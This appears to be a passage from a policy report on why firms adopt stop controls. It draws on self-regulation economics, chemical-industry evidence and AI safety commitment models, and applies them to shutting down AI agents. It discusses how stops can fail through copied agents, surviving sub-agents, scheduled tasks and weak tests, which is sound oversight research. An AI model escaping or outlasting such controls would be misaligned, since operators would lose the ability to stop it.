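A stop feature seems more likely to spread if the firm gains something from it, such as a selling point or protection from its own losses. Who bears the harm explains adoption less well than one might expect. Most saw users don't pay for contact detection, even though they risk their own fingers. Apple built the phone lock before any law required it, although the lock mainly helps other owners.

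The timing also suggests that firms respond to the threat of a rule. Carmakers, phone companies and generator makers all made pledges or wrote standards while regulators or legislators were considering a mandate.

### Acting early to avoid a stricter rule

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of firms that act voluntarily to forestall regulation. The paper is about pollution, but its reasoning also applies to stop controls. In the model, firms first decide how much to do voluntarily. People who want a stricter rule see what the firms have done and decide whether a campaign is worth its cost. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The firms then compete in the market under whatever rule results.

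Here is an example with invented figures, all per year. Faulty agents cost the public $100 million. A strict rule on stop controls would prevent $60 million of that harm and cost firms $50 million to meet. Campaigning for the rule would cost the public $25 million, and firms would spend $10 million fighting it. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns, because it gains $35 million after paying for the campaign. The firms then pay a total of $60 million to fight the rule and comply with it.

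Suppose the firms instead build a simpler control that prevents $36 million of harm and costs them $20 million. A campaign could then prevent only another $24 million of harm, which is less than the $25 million it would cost, so nobody campaigns. The firms save $40 million. The public is $1 million better off than with the strict rule because it does not pay for a campaign. But agents do $64 million of harm, compared with $40 million under the strict rule.

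How much firms do voluntarily depends on how hard it is to campaign for rules. If a campaign cost $70 million, nobody would start one, and firms would not need to act. Very cheap campaigns can also discourage voluntary measures. In the full model, these measures raise the standard that a campaign would eventually win, so firms may have to offer so much to prevent a campaign that they would rather fight it. Firms also prevent fewer rules when they act separately, since each would prefer its competitors to pay.

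The model's assumptions that voluntary measures are binding and that the public can see how good they are may not hold for AI agents. A provider can weaken a stop control in the next update, and outsiders cannot easily judge the control's quality. Campaigners might therefore drop their demands in return for a control that prevents much less harm than they think.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. In the working-paper version, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) examined 17 toxic chemicals whose releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule limited them. Releases per unit of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. But membership is only an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, and group members may have pressured firms in other ways.

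Voluntary programmes can also reduce demand for rules. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation, most of all when every company in the industry took part. The carmakers' pledge was the kind most likely to have this effect, because nearly the whole industry signed it. The phone pledge did not stop Minnesota or California from legislating.

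A firm may also act early because it wants regulation. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) gives the example of DuPont, which volunteered in 1988 to stop making refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, and its decision helped persuade governments to agree on a full phase-out, which benefited it more than its competitors. SawStop sought regulation more directly by petitioning for a mandate that few other firms could meet.

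Lyon adds that the US government tends to set up voluntary programmes when political resistance has ruled out stronger measures, so participants have little to fear if they do badly. That may partly explain why the White House AI commitments achieved less than the carmakers' pledge.

### What a voluntary code did for chemical plants

The most thoroughly studied case of self-regulation is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts. Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. In its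 first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme against government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

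Firms that joined were dirtier by this measure than firms that did not, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, but that method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it made things worse.

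In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They reached a harsher conclusion, finding that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also criticised the production figures King and Lenox relied on, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

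The same two researchers found that the programme did much better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the main result was significant only at the 10% level and a second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave an estimate less than a quarter as large.

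In their slides on the accident study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by what each goal was worth to the firm. Preventing accidents lowers a firm's liability and insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can achieve a lot. Cutting pollution can require expensive new equipment and may bring the firm no profit. A limit that protects a trading firm from its own software is like accident prevention in this respect, while a control that protects people from somebody else's agent is more like pollution control.

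King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They drew a comparison with the nuclear industry, whose own inspection body could report a plant to the government regulator. Responsible Care later made outside certification compulsory, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the original codes specified management practices and left results to each firm, so an auditor could confirm that a firm followed a procedure without learning whether the procedure worked.

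The programme may still have served the industry's interests. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A pledge on stop controls could likewise protect AI companies from each other's scandals without making their agents easier to stop.

### A pledge with a penalty for breaking it

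*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the kind of penalty that Responsible Care lacked. In the model, two developers race to build an AI product and win a large prize. Each can spend money and time on safety precautions, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out its own winnings.

Suppose two developers can each work 1.5 times as fast by skipping precautions. If skipping them would lead to disaster more than about 78% of the time, developers take precautions anyway. If the risk is below about 33%, the gain in speed outweighs it for both. Between those two levels, developers tend to skip precautions even though they would do better if both took them.

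Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. The promise held only if both agreed, and if one developer broke it, its rival or an outside institution slowed that developer down. Nobody punished a developer for refusing to promise, but refusing brought no advantage, because the most successful strategy in the middle range was to take precautions only with a partner that had also promised. In simulations, these promises generally reduced risk-taking in the middle range when penalties alone were weak. They also did not discourage low-risk development, whereas penalties for everyone sometimes did.

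The result depends on breaches always being visible, which would require a good test of each developer's precautions. The model also includes only harm to the developers. If it included harm to others, such as a supplier who cuts timber for a mistaken order, the range of conditions in which speed is best for everyone would shrink, and letting firms opt out would look less attractive. The model is a simulation with no data on real firms, so it supports adding penalties to a pledge but cannot show how large they should be.

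### Which instruments changed what

The most direct way to get firms to add a feature is to ban the sale of products without it. The mower rule and California's phone law both did this, although phone locks were already spreading. Public reporting got carmakers to add a feature without a legal duty when they had a numerical target and regulators published each firm's progress. Liability had less effect, as the aftermath of the Osorio verdict showed. Rules that require a feature to be on by default affect its use more than its installation, because a phone can have a lock that its owner never turns on.

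Performance tests had the clearest effect on quality. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes rules that prescribe a design from rules that set a required result or make a firm manage its own risks. The mower rule set a required result and left the design to makers. But a weak test has limited effect, which is why IIHS's ratings probably did more for automatic braking than the pledge's own threshold.

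Inspection can find weaknesses that a product test misses, but it helps only if firms act on the findings, and Citigroup did not act in time. The fines came afterwards, as liability usually does, so they were more useful as a lesson for other firms than as protection for the market that day.

Getting people to use a feature was the hardest part. The seat-belt interlock was on by default and raised belt use, but it was dropped because drivers disliked it. A default works better when it seldom interrupts people, as with the phone lock. When a feature does interrupt people, it helps to remove their reason for bypassing it, and the setup mode on industrial machines does this.

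Automatic stop features work without anyone having to react, but people still set the threshold and decide whether to heed a warning. Product tests and public reports would not have given Knight the stopping procedure it lacked. The EU's trading rules come closest to providing one, because they also cover staff and procedures.

### What AI companies will probably build by themselves

Agent makers already have reasons to include a basic stop button. It costs little, it saves users from waiting for a failed task to finish, and corporate buyers want control over what runs in their systems. Some buyers will pay for more control, which is why MuleSoft can sell a kill switch as a product. Controls that prevent a customer's own losses should spread fastest, for the same reason that Responsible Care seems to have done more to reduce accidents than pollution.

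Market pressure to add stop features is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A furniture maker whose agent orders hinges has a reason to pay for a limit on those orders, but less reason to pay for a feature that lets suppliers turn the agent off.

Control of an agent is also split among several firms, so each firm can build a stop into its own part and still leave the agent able to act through another firm's part. No single firm gets credit for a complete stop, and each can plausibly blame the others when a stop fails. Makers of mowers and saws never had this problem, because one company designed the whole product.

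The bills in Congress give AI companies a reason to act before a law passes. If the companies follow the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, they will do enough to make a campaign for a law seem unnecessary. Legislators can easily see whether a product has a stop button, but not whether the button ends scheduled tasks and sub-agents, so companies will be tempted to concentrate on the button. An industry-wide pledge would also be harder to arrange than it was for twenty carmakers, because anyone can publish an agent framework.

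### Where the older cases are a poor guide

A mower normally reaches the shop with the same brake that passed its test, but an agent can change every week. An update to the model, the software or a connected service could break a stop control that worked the day before. The trading industry is a better precedent than mowers, because ESMA expects firms to retest their controls after major changes. But updates also let a provider repair every hosted agent at once, while a saw maker cannot add contact detection to saws already sold.

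A more serious difference is that agents can be copied. An emergency stop on a lathe only has to stop that lathe, but a provider may run thousands of copies of an agent. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it at first missed one version. To stop an agent completely, an operator needs a current list of its copies and the tasks they have started, similar to the order records that EU trading firms keep. Such a list cannot cover copies that other people make from published weights.

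The older mandates also relied on an agreed test of whether a stop had worked, which agents may lack. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, show what can happen without such a test. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that EU and Californian law calls for robust marking without defining how robust it must be. In their small test of text and audio, detectors recognised nine of ten original outputs but only one of twenty after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or added noise. Image and video watermarks survived in nineteen of twenty cases. A company could claim to have a watermark in either case, and could similarly claim to have a stop button whether or not it worked reliably.

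A first test for agents would not be hard to design. A tester could give an agent a scheduled task, a sub-agent and a fresh access token, press stop halfway through a job, and record every action that still went through in the next hour. It would be harder to decide what counts as a pass when some of those actions depend on another firm's system. Zhu and Wang's proposed method would return "indeterminate" if that system did not respond. Standard-setters would have to decide whether a product with that result may be sold.

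Someone independent would also have to run the test. Nemecek and colleagues cite the American scheme for encryption products, in which accredited private laboratories test the products, the standards agency NIST validates the results, and government purchasing depends on those results. Clark and Hadfield would go further and require companies to buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by the government. These regulators might update a test faster than an agency could, but a company could choose a lenient one, so the government would have to check the regulators' results.
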